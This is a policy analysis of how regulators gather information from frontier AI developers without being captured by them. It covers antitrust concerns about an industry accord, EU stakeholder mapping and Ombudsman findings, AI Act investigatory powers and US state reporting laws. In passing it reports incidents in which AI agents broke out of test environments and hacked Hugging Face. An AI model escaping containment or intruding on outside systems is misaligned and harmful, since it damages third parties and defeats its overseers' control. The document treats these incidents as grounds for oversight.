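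Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a competition forum in Seoul that powerful firms spend heavily to persuade officials to adopt "their own handcrafted set of rules", which look sensible but protect monopolies (*Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He cited Stigler's 1971 article and warned that hasty rules on AI could entrench the large technology companies.

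In September 2026 the FTC chair went further at a Georgetown University event, giving what he described as a personal opinion. He said companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety and coordinate a slower pace of development. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

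Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates. His position is consistent because a voluntary pledge imposes no costs on companies that did not sign it, but his suspicion would apply to a law based on the pledge.

The request for a waiver deserves more suspicion than the request for rules. Several antitrust experts said that existing law already lets companies share information to prevent catastrophes, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. A waiver would matter most if the companies wanted to agree on when to train or release models. Such an agreement would resemble one between competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law normally forbids. According to Crowell & Moring, private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of this kind, and the accord's regular meetings to set standards could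 raise similar concerns.

The cost argument is weakest for companies at the frontier, since $20 million would have added only about 0.1% to OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. The burden would fall on smaller companies if the law also covered them, which the accord's wording allows. It refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy models than train them. A company that sells a service built on someone else's model could need its own board committee.

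Ferguson has also argued that entry is getting easier. In August 2026 he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, fixed compliance costs will matter more. A requirement that costs $20 million to meet adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 20% to that of a $100 million one.

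Ferguson's alternative is to punish harm once it is proven, as antitrust law usually does. That suits overcharging, which a court can measure and a company can repay, but is much less suitable for an AI-assisted attack that kills people. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, distrusts the companies just as much but wants Congress to regulate them. She calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

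### The reply

The accord would be a poor barrier against competitors, because it does not bind companies that did not sign it. The companies had also asked for more. According to AI Central, Amodei had called for a slowdown in development and for outside evaluators working inside the companies, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California's safety bills. After signing, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

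AI Central argues that the benefit comes from the suggestion that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress copied the four layers, the signatories would have written the law and would comply with it on its first day, while everyone else would have to build the same organisation from scratch. That worry about a future law is reasonable, but so far nobody has paid anything because of the accord. Congress could also exempt small companies. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would exempt the small company in the example above from those duties.

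A voluntary agreement also gives officials something to check quickly. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, whereas a statute requiring audits could take years to pass and survive court challenges. The FTC already acts against false claims about AI products, so a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might be taking a legal risk. The agency can also investigate without relying on the agreement. AI Central reported that the day after the signing, the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they had contained and disclosed the recent incidents.

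Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that contains many of the same principles, including independent evaluation. An agreement that depends on one president's goodwill can disappear under the next unless Congress turns it into law. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments at the White House. In its announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order, which Biden signed that October. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

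### What a demand for regulation proves

A company's public call for strict rules is weak evidence that it wants them if it doesn't expect to get them. Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected a slowdown, so in September 2026 a chief executive could ask Washington for one at little risk. The request also had benefits, because more than seven in ten voters told a Quinnipiac University poll that they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. A specialist quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* thinks frontier companies have good reasons to raise alarms, but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

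What happened in private is more informative, but hard to attribute to any one company. In May, Axios reported that the leading developers saw cooperation with the White House as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. The final order allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's reporters, who describe the cut as the industry's "latest victory" in averting heavier oversight. The industry includes companies that never asked for strict rules, so this does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI lobbied against their own public positions. Officials could find out by asking who requested the shorter period.

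Support for a specific bill is better evidence than a speech if the bill might pass and would burden the supporter. OpenAI's change of position in California is stronger evidence if it came before the bills were certain to pass.

The exemptions a company accepts also help reveal its motives. A company worried about catastrophic risk has little reason to oppose exempting businesses whose models pose no such risk, while a company trying to block competitors would resist the exemption. Anthropic does fairly well on this test, since the lower compute threshold it recommends is meant only for large developers. Support for a general slowdown is more ambiguous evidence of motive. A slowdown that bound every developer would help preserve the leading company's advantage, and Anthropic had the strongest public model, but one that bound only the leaders could let their rivals catch up.

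A company's motives don't determine whether the rule it supports is good, so officials still have to judge what the rule would do. They can use those motives to decide which of the company's claims to check first.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

A list of principles, such as the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, has little effect unless someone checks compliance and penalises breaches. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which does both for American stockbrokers.

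FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by the brokers it supervises. It works because membership is compulsory for almost every firm that deals with the public, and because it can fine members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without those powers, an industry-funded body for AI would be much like the Frontier Model Forum, but with a larger budget.

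Industry funding could reduce the burden on small companies if fees rose with revenue, as FINRA's do. If the two developers in the example shared their combined $40 million bill in proportion to revenue, the small one would pay about $400,000 instead of $20 million.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but there are only about half a dozen frontier AI companies. If six companies paid equal shares to fund a similar body, each would supply a sixth of its budget, and the body would find it hard to punish any of them. One frontier developer's blueprint for regulation relies on private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues in response that with only about five companies to assess, a government-run service could be faster and more independent.

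## How does stakeholder mapping in an impact analysis treat frontier developers?

Officials planning an audit law or an industry-funded body have to decide whom to consult before they write the rules. In an impact analysis, they do this through stakeholder mapping. The European Commission's staff manual, *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), describes the method in a chapter called Tool 52.

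### How officials draw the map

Officials start by collecting what earlier studies and consultations already contain. They then identify the gaps that outsiders could fill and decide for each topic whether they need figures or descriptions. The Commission tells them to include controversial and highly uncertain issues and to watch for blind spots. This may be the most useful step for frontier AI, because officials who write down a precise gap, such as the number of agents a company runs on unreleased models, can tell later whether anyone filled it. The Commission expects them to check this when the answers arrive and to use other tools to get whatever is still missing.

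Officials then list the groups that the policy concerns. The Commission suggests eight broad categories, from citizens and businesses to universities and public authorities, and divides businesses only by size. OpenAI would therefore be in the same category, large enterprises, as a supermarket chain that uses ChatGPT to answer customers' emails. METR, the non-profit evaluator, could count as a non-governmental organisation or as a research institution, and a former OpenAI engineer would be an individual expert citizen. The list is only a starting point, so officials can add a category for frontier developers, but they have to think of it themselves.

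Officials can check for overlooked groups using six tests that the Commission borrowed from the Consultation Institute, a British organisation. Three tests cover people whom the policy affects directly, indirectly, or only in particular circumstances. The other three cover people whose help is needed for the policy, people who know the subject or have a reputation for knowing it, and people likely to take an interest.

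Officials next sort the groups by interest, influence and expertise. Tool 52 has no definition or scale for these traits, so two officials could sort the same groups differently. The Commission does tell them to look beyond the "obvious" stakeholders for groups that risk being excluded.

The map then helps officials choose their consultation methods. An initiative with an impact assessment normally needs a 12-week online public consultation, and officials can add targeted consultations of chosen groups. They can skip the public consultation if the issue is very technical and of little interest to the general public. How to count the computation used in reinforcement learning would probably qualify for this exception, although the answer can decide which companies a law covers.

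Officials can also hold exploratory consultations before the Commission has decided to propose anything. They consult those who "have the information", which on frontier AI mostly means the developers. These consultations can help set the Commission's agenda, and the developers may already have shaped officials' idea of the problem by the time the required formal consultation begins.

### Other ways of deciding who counts

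The British government's 2018 consultation principles are much shorter, and tell officials to consider the full range of people, businesses and voluntary bodies that a policy affects and to target particular groups if necessary. Australia's guide to impact analysis has officials answer seven questions, one of which is whom they consulted and how they used the feedback. A minister can learn from the answer what the consultation changed, which a ranking made at the start can't show. The Commission wants its staff to give a similar account in a report after the consultation.

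The OECD pays more attention to unequal resources. Its *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union* notes that small businesses and disadvantaged people often struggle to get a hearing. It also criticises governments for consulting too late. In its 2018 indicators, 21 of the 28 countries then in the EU always consulted on draft laws, but only Belgium, Italy and the United Kingdom uniformly required officials to consult while they were still discussing the problem and possible solutions. Well-connected companies have the most to gain from early consultation, so for frontier AI the advice to start early works only if officials open that stage to everyone. The OECD also found that EU governments rarely checked whether consultation had improved their rules, so there is little evidence on how well any method of mapping performs.

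In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a different set of traits to explain which stakeholders managers pay attention to: power, legitimacy and urgency. A group with all three gets priority, while a group with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power depends on someone more powerful to take up its cause.

A developer facing a new rule has power, and it has a legitimate claim because the rule would bind it. If the rule would delay a release, the claim is also urgent. People whom an escaped model might harm have a legitimate claim but little power, and their claim rarely looks urgent before an accident. The theory predicts who will get attention rather than recommending who should, so officials can use it as a warning about their own habits. Its criteria don't include expertise, so a developer would come first even if it knew nothing that officials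 needed.

### A worked example: reports on models used in-house

Suppose the Commission wanted frontier developers to report regularly on models they use only in-house, covering what the models can do, what the company allows them to do, and what has gone wrong. The example and its scores are illustrative.

Developers meet four of the six tests. The rule would bind them, they would have to supply the reports, they know the subject, and they would certainly take an interest. When officials consider whose help the policy needs, they must also consider who could "obstruct implementation unless co-operating". That is sensible if the rule is to work, but it means that a company is included partly because it has the power to obstruct. Meta and Google had that power when they cast doubt on signing the EU's Code of Practice.

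The people the reports would protect are harder to find, because the tests mostly concern people whose lives the policy will change. If a report leads a company to stop a dangerous experiment, nobody outside notices any change. An official who thinks hard about indirect effects might still list Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents hacked, and the security teams at banks and hospitals that would have to deal with the next attack.

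On the Commission's three traits, scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the map might look like this:

| Group | Interest | Influence | Expertise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Smaller AI firms | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Independent evaluators | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Civil society groups | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| General public | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Smaller firms get a 2 for interest because the rule would not bind them yet but might later. Evaluators such as METR know how to test models, but they see unreleased ones only by invitation. Civil society groups have some influence because they can embarrass a government, but they know little about what happens inside the companies.

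Developers score highest in every column, and they would still rank first if an official changed any two numbers in the table by one point. Officials who follow this map would probably invite developers to workshops and private meetings and offer the public only an online questionnaire.

The three traits leave out who would suffer if an internal model went wrong, whether officials could check what a group tells them, and whether the group has other ways to reach officials. The next table adds these. For the last trait, a 3 means the group has few other ways to reach officials.

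| Group | Exposure to harm | Checkable claims | Lack of other access | Total of all six traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Smaller AI firms | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Independent evaluators | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Civil society groups | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| General public | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Smaller firms score 3 on exposure because of what happened to Hugging Face. Developers score 2, since a model that escapes control can damage its own company's systems first. Officials can look up the published work that civil society groups cite, but they cannot check a developer's account of a model that nobody else has seen. A good opinion survey would give reliable answers from the public, while an online questionnaire is answered only by people who choose to fill it in.

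The gap between first and last place has shrunk from six points to three, and developers now share first place with smaller firms. If one of the developers' scores were a point lower, they would be level with civil society groups.

The totals are a poor guide, though. Independent evaluators score lowest on all six traits combined, yet they may be officials' best source, apart from the developer, on how dangerous an internal model is. Adding the scores also mixes different kinds of claim, since exposure to harm is a reason to listen to people's priorities and expertise is a reason to ask for facts. Officials would do better to use each column separately. They can use the expertise scores to decide whom to question about how the models behave, and they can ask for records instead of assurances where the score for checkable claims is low. They need to seek out groups with few other routes, which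 takes time and money.

Multiplying each group's scores for expertise and checkable claims gives developers 3 out of a possible 9, smaller firms and evaluators 4, civil society groups 3 and the public 2. No group scores high on both, so a gap remains whichever groups officials invite. The Commission's instruction to use other tools for questions that consultation leaves unanswered would apply here.

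Expertise also varies by question, which a single score per group hides. Developers know best how many agents they run and what those agents may do. But the rule would also have to set a deadline for reporting incidents, and a hospital's security team may know more than OpenAI about how much damage an intruder can do in 15 days. The Commission's advice to work topic by topic allows officials to draw a separate map for each question, and developers would rank at the top of only some of them.

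### Hearing a group and believing it

Stakeholder mapping helps officials decide whom to hear and by what method, but not how much weight to give what they hear. In *Embedding consultation procedures*, Meuwese (2011) asks whether a participant's influence on EU law-making should depend on whom it represents or on the quality of its input. The Commission's impact assessments lean towards quality, because they aim to put all stakeholders on an equal footing. For frontier AI the two criteria conflict, because developers can offer the best information but represent few people.

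Meuwese doubts the usual view that consultation and impact assessment strengthen each other. Powerful organisations find it easier to take part in open consultations because they have the money and expertise. Impact assessments generally do not account well for public opinion or for how a policy distributes gains and losses. The Commission warned its own staff in 2009 that an open consultation is unlikely to give a fully representative picture of opinions.

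Tool 52 and the chapter after it contain several safeguards. When officials invite only chosen participants, they should publish the selection criteria and the participants' names and groups. They must publish the contributions, or at least an account of them. Any contractor who helps should have no interest in the policy area. Officials should also break down the responses by group, because 78% agreement among all respondents may only reflect which group sent in the most forms. These rules make favouritism easier to spot but do little about a developer's advantage in information, since a company can comply with all of them and still choose which facts to submit.

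It is debatable whether these rules governed the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The Commission wrote them for its own initiatives, and independent chairs wrote the Code. Article 56 of the AI Act also set some stakeholders' roles in advance. It lets the AI Office invite model providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and others may only support the process. But the Commission ran the consultation, and its rules extend to consultation work it outsources.

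The workshops for model providers only partly meet these rules. The selection criterion was public, but a full list of participants and the minutes reportedly were not. The toolbox also sets a stricter standard for contractors than the AI Office's tender does, and a consultancy that sells Microsoft's products would struggle to meet it.

### AI rules without an assessment

The Commission assessed the impact of the AI Act before proposing it in April 2021, but the proposal had no rules on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added these rules later, including the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's assessment therefore could not show who would gain or lose from them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that the assessment put the maximum compliance cost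 for companies at €10,000. Commission staff have since acknowledged that several costs could be higher.

The same thing can happen with any EU law. In April 2026 the European Commission complained in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* that Parliament no longer assesses its own substantial amendments and that the Council never has. The Commission wants both to estimate the costs or savings of such amendments and to list the stakeholders they affect in a short template. If Parliament and the Council had done this in 2023, they would have had to name the companies above 10²⁵ operations and the people the rules were meant to protect. However, all the Commission's examples of substantial amendments add costs for companies or public bodies, and none removes a safeguard.

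Voluntary arrangements can avoid stakeholder mapping altogether. The American requirement for cost-benefit analysis applies to rules that agencies issue, not to pledges like the White House accord. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, so it did not need a regulation, which officials would have had to assess. In California, committee analyses of a bill usually end with a list of registered supporters and opponents. The list shows legislators which side a company is on, but not what it knows or whom the bill would protect.

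The Commission missed a chance to map stakeholders properly when it proposed changes to the AI Act in the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". As Niestadt notes, the toolbox requires an assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options, and it clearly had a choice here. The proposal delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems until technical standards were available, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, wanted fixed dates instead, and telecoms companies wanted a year's delay after the standards were ready. The proposal also affected frontier developers directly, because it would give the AI Office central supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

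The Commission gathered some evidence through a four-week call that ended on 14 October, and it published the proposal five weeks later. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied this and a related proposal, estimates the effects of the changes and includes an annex of more than 40 pages on the consultations. According to Niestadt, the main figure for the AI changes was a saving of up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of the saving came from replacing the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI.

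EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and did not make proper use of the Advisory Forum that the AI Act provides for. EDRi opposed many of the changes, so it is not neutral. But the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, concludes in *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* that the two omnibus proposals make substantive changes without a proper assessment of their effects. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed two of the AI changes, which concern staff training and the registration of some systems. This much disagreement suggests that the changes are more than technical corrections.

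### What the Ombudsman found

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has examined three cases, none about AI, in which the European Commission called a proposal urgent and skipped both the impact assessment and the public consultation. The proposals concerned companies' duties to prevent human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains, measures against migrant smuggling, and environmental conditions on farm subsidies. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (November 2025) concluded that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration.

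In the supply chain case, the Commission held a two-day "reality check" and a workshop with selected stakeholders in February 2025. Most of those invited represented industry. The Commission could not explain to the Ombudsman how it had selected them or ensured balance. Its departments had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday, to comment on the draft. The only record of the decision to do without an impact assessment was an email from a senior official that gave no reason.

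The farming case is closer to the problem with frontier AI. The Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations because, it said, they could give the most hands-on information about the burden on farmers. It said it already knew roughly what environmental groups thought and wanted to talk to those "directly concerned". A government that consulted only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about models used in-house could make the same defence. The Ombudsman was not convinced that a proposal that might affect the environment directly concerned only farmers, or that the Commission could not have heard others in the same period. The Commission published its evidence nine months after the proposal, when the law had already been in place for seven months.

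The Commission's main defence was that its better regulation rules do not bind it. The Ombudsman, citing the EU courts, replied that an authority that publishes rules for itself limits its own discretion and cannot depart from them without good reasons. Her recommendations are not binding either, so a group that the Commission leaves out has a better argument than before but still no reliable way to enforce the rules. Meuwese had pointed out in 2011 that the EU courts review such matters only marginally.

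In June 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the cases with its *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026). The Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's reply but judged its promises too general to assess. The complainants wanted the rules to specify how officials map stakeholders for targeted consultations, and argued that reality checks usually include only company representatives. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether reality checks allow balanced representation. It also noted that by April the Commission's list of promises no longer included one from February, that the documents replacing an impact assessment would summarise what stakeholders had said.

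The European Ombudsman has also opened an inquiry that concerns AI. According to her *Annual Report 2025*, a civil society organisation complained about CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write the technical standards for the AI Act. They do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings, so outsiders cannot map the participants, even though the Commission tied the delay of the high-risk rules to these standards.

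### The revision of 2026

The Commission began changing its rules with the April 2026 paper, in which it promises more impact assessments, but narrower ones focused on a proposal's key impacts. It aims to consult the public only once on each initiative, and may shorten the standard 12-week period by up to six weeks if it also holds other consultations. For urgent proposals, it will in principle issue a call for evidence and may add targeted consultations or reality checks. In exceptional cases, the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive these steps too.

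Four considerations help determine whether a proposal is urgent: shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The Ombudsman called the last one too vague. The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for more equal access to policymakers, says that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, has no power to judge whether a proposal is really urgent. Critics writing in the legal forum Verfassungsblog (2026) argued that the Commission was legitimising its habit of cutting back assessments.

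A call for evidence also comes before the Commission has worked out its options, so respondents have to guess what it might propose. The Ombudsman wants them to be able to comment on the options as well. The Commission's call for evidence on better regulation gives an idea of who responds. Of the 288 responses, 122 came from business associations and companies, 65 from non-governmental organisations and four from consumer organisations.

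In June more than 60 civil society groups and trade unions protested in an open letter, epicenter.works' *A slide away from better regulation, not progress towards it* (2026), that the changes "create a hierarchy of stakeholders" with companies at the top. The Commission replied in August that it would limit exceptions strictly and that targeted consultations would complement public ones. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, objects in *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026) that the criteria for urgency are still loose and that recording an exception afterwards does not prevent it. Criticism also came from the EESC, an official EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups. In September it supported simpler rules but called for stronger evidence and clearer safeguards (*Better regulation does not mean deregulation*,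 2026). At the end of August the Commission was still revising the guidelines and the toolbox, and their details will matter more than the April paper.

The urgency criteria will be hard to apply to frontier AI, because acting quickly is sometimes justified. A 12-week consultation that opened on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview would have closed on 30 June, after the AI Security Institute had tested a newer version. Officials who have to act within days will consult whoever can answer in that time, usually the developers and a few testing bodies. They could prepare by mapping stakeholders before an emergency, since the groups with a stake in a rule on frontier models change much more slowly than the models do. A hospital security team that officials had already identified, for example, could answer a phone call as quickly as a developer's policy staff.

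## Which arrangements keep the information and limit the influence?

Once officials know whom to consult, they still have to get answers from companies that may be harmed by answering. In the 1990s David Kessler, head of the US Food and Drug Administration, wanted to know whether cigarette makers controlled the nicotine in their products. The agency's chemists ran tests hundreds of times and found nothing useful. Kessler learned far more from current and former tobacco employees, and from patent applications in which the companies boasted of their techniques.

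Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, conclude from cases like this that regulators should first try to get information from an industry, and reproduce it themselves only as a last resort. They compare six tactics, from formal orders to phone calls, and ask which can make a company reveal something against its interest.

### Why one company talks when the others stay silent

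Facts about one company's product often reveal information about the whole industry, so companies all gain if they all keep quiet. Coglianese and colleagues describe this as a game between two firms, with illustrative payoffs. Each firm gets 10 if both stay silent and 6 if both talk to the regulator. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.

A company that is sure its rival will stay silent will stay silent too, because silence is then worth 10 and talking is worth 8. But if the rival talks with probability *p*, silence is worth 10(1 − *p*) and talking is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 6*p*, or 8 − 2*p*. Talking is therefore the better choice once *p* exceeds one in four.

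The payoffs can also differ between companies. Suppose one firm would get 11 for talking alone, because the resulting rule would hurt its competitor more. That firm will talk whatever the competitor does, and a competitor that expects this will talk too. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, propellants that damage the ozone layer. S. C. Johnson had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in few of its products. When it announced that it would stop using them entirely, officials learned that a ban was feasible.

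OpenAI and Anthropic behaved a little like this when they published training figures to support opposite views on pretraining loss. But the game applies less well to facts about a single company, such as what its unreleased model can do, because its rivals do not know them.

Of the six tactics, Coglianese and colleagues rate only informal contact, such as phone calls and private meetings, as highly useful both for finding companies willing to talk and for giving them a reason to. Public hearings do worse because competitors can see which companies talked and punish them. A former vice-president of a large American retailer told the researchers that competitors sometimes tried to hold up the company's building projects after it cooperated with regulators. They also cite a study of 16 proposed rules that agencies changed before issuing them. New evidence from public comments substantially influenced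 one, and informal political processes changed 14.

Access is also most unequal in informal contact, as the study of American air pollution rules found. Coglianese and colleagues consider the fear of informality misplaced, because companies will pass on favourable information under any procedure. But companies also use private conversations to make requests and offer interpretations, and nobody else is there to dispute them.

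They accept that secrecy needs limits. Agencies could keep records of their conversations confidential for three to five years and then release them. Anything critical to a rule would still have to appear in its public justification, so officials would need to confirm it by open means. For frontier AI, a year might be enough to protect most technical details, since newer models appear quickly. But even a one-year delay would be too long for anyone who wanted to object to a rule made in the meantime.

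Officials could reduce the problem by treating facts and requests differently. A company may need confidentiality to describe a flaw in an unreleased model, but not to ask that assessing discrimination become optional, as Google and Microsoft did in their papers to EU governments. Officials would lose little information by publishing such papers at once, with a log of who met whom and about what, but this would not reveal what people say on the phone.

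### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Three articles of the Act give the Commission its main powers to get information and act on it.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a company to hand over documents and any further information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent, according to the Commission's *Article 91*.

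Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. According to the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can do this if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, according to a recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, 3% would be $135 million.

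The European Commission settled the details of testing in July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for source code, model weights (the trained parameters), the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

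These are much stronger tools than the Commission had in May, when it was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic, but a legal right to demand access helps little if officials hesitate to use it. In September, more than five weeks after the powers took effect, the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 but not the newer 5.1.

The AI Office has used the first of the three powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests that the office sent in late August. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance.

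On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-outs, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

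Companies that used to volunteer information may answer only what officials ask once disclosure is compulsory. Before enforcement began, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents privately before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Coglianese and colleagues expect formal orders to damage such relationships, and advise regulators to try willing sources first unless the matter is urgent or they only need to confirm something they already know. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether companies are volunteering less to the Commission.

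The Act has a gap at the testing stage, where developers know most. Some lawyers think it does not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, officials can investigate a break-out but cannot demand the tests that might have prevented it. Companies may challenge even the power to investigate in court.

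The AI Office also needs staff to use these powers. It added 38 people for enforcement, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. That is little more than one for each company in the second set of requests. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's difficulty in recruiting to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states, and reports that its safety unit had no head. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Commission team that supervises large online platforms had more staff than the Office and years of experience in competition cases. It also raises the question of whether the Office would make requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. Sending more than 30 at once suggests routine use, but it also gives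 the Office more than 30 replies to check.

### What California and New York require

The two American state laws cover part of what the EU leaves out by requiring large developers to send officials quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

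SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This attaches a penalty to some of what economists call cheap talk, but the penalty is low, since California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. Companies may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later see what they left out.

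Unlike Article 92 in the EU, neither law gives officials a right to test a model. A California official can therefore read that an internal model poses little risk but cannot check, while an EU official could check only once the model is on the market or has escaped.

Coglianese and colleagues identify three weaknesses of compulsory reporting. Companies resent the paperwork and lobby against it. Officials must already know enough to ask the right question, since companies rarely volunteer more than they are asked for. Officials can also hardly tell when a company has left something out of a report, though they easily notice when it sends nothing.

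Their best evidence for the last weakness comes from an American law that requires chemical companies to send the Environmental Protection Agency any studies they have on toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day. When the agency waived penalties for five years, companies submitted 11,000 old studies they had never disclosed. Some said the rules had been unclear, so part of the backlog may reflect confusion that a precise definition could have prevented.

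California could try a similar amnesty for past incidents in which agents left their test environments. It would help officials count these incidents, but it would also excuse companies that had not reported them. An amnesty works only if companies expect penalties once it ends, and a $1 million ceiling may be too low to persuade them to report.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would change which companies have to report. They argue that the chief task of frontier rules, for now, is perhaps to help policymakers understand the risks, so a law should cover companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research or computing. Currently, a regulator may need facts about a hidden model to show that the law applies, whereas a company's total spending is easier to establish.

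A spending test would also be harder to manipulate than a computing threshold for each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that regulators would have to answer to apply such a threshold, such as whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. Companies have reason to prefer whichever answer keeps a model below the threshold. But a spending test would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

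### Testers, and who pays them

A public testing body can correct a company's account only if it has skilled staff and access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had both for Mythos Preview but not for Mythos 5.1. The US government's AI Action Plan assigns the testing centre CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks (the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*), but developers are not obliged to cooperate. Finland and Estonia want the EU to have its own independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models (Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*).

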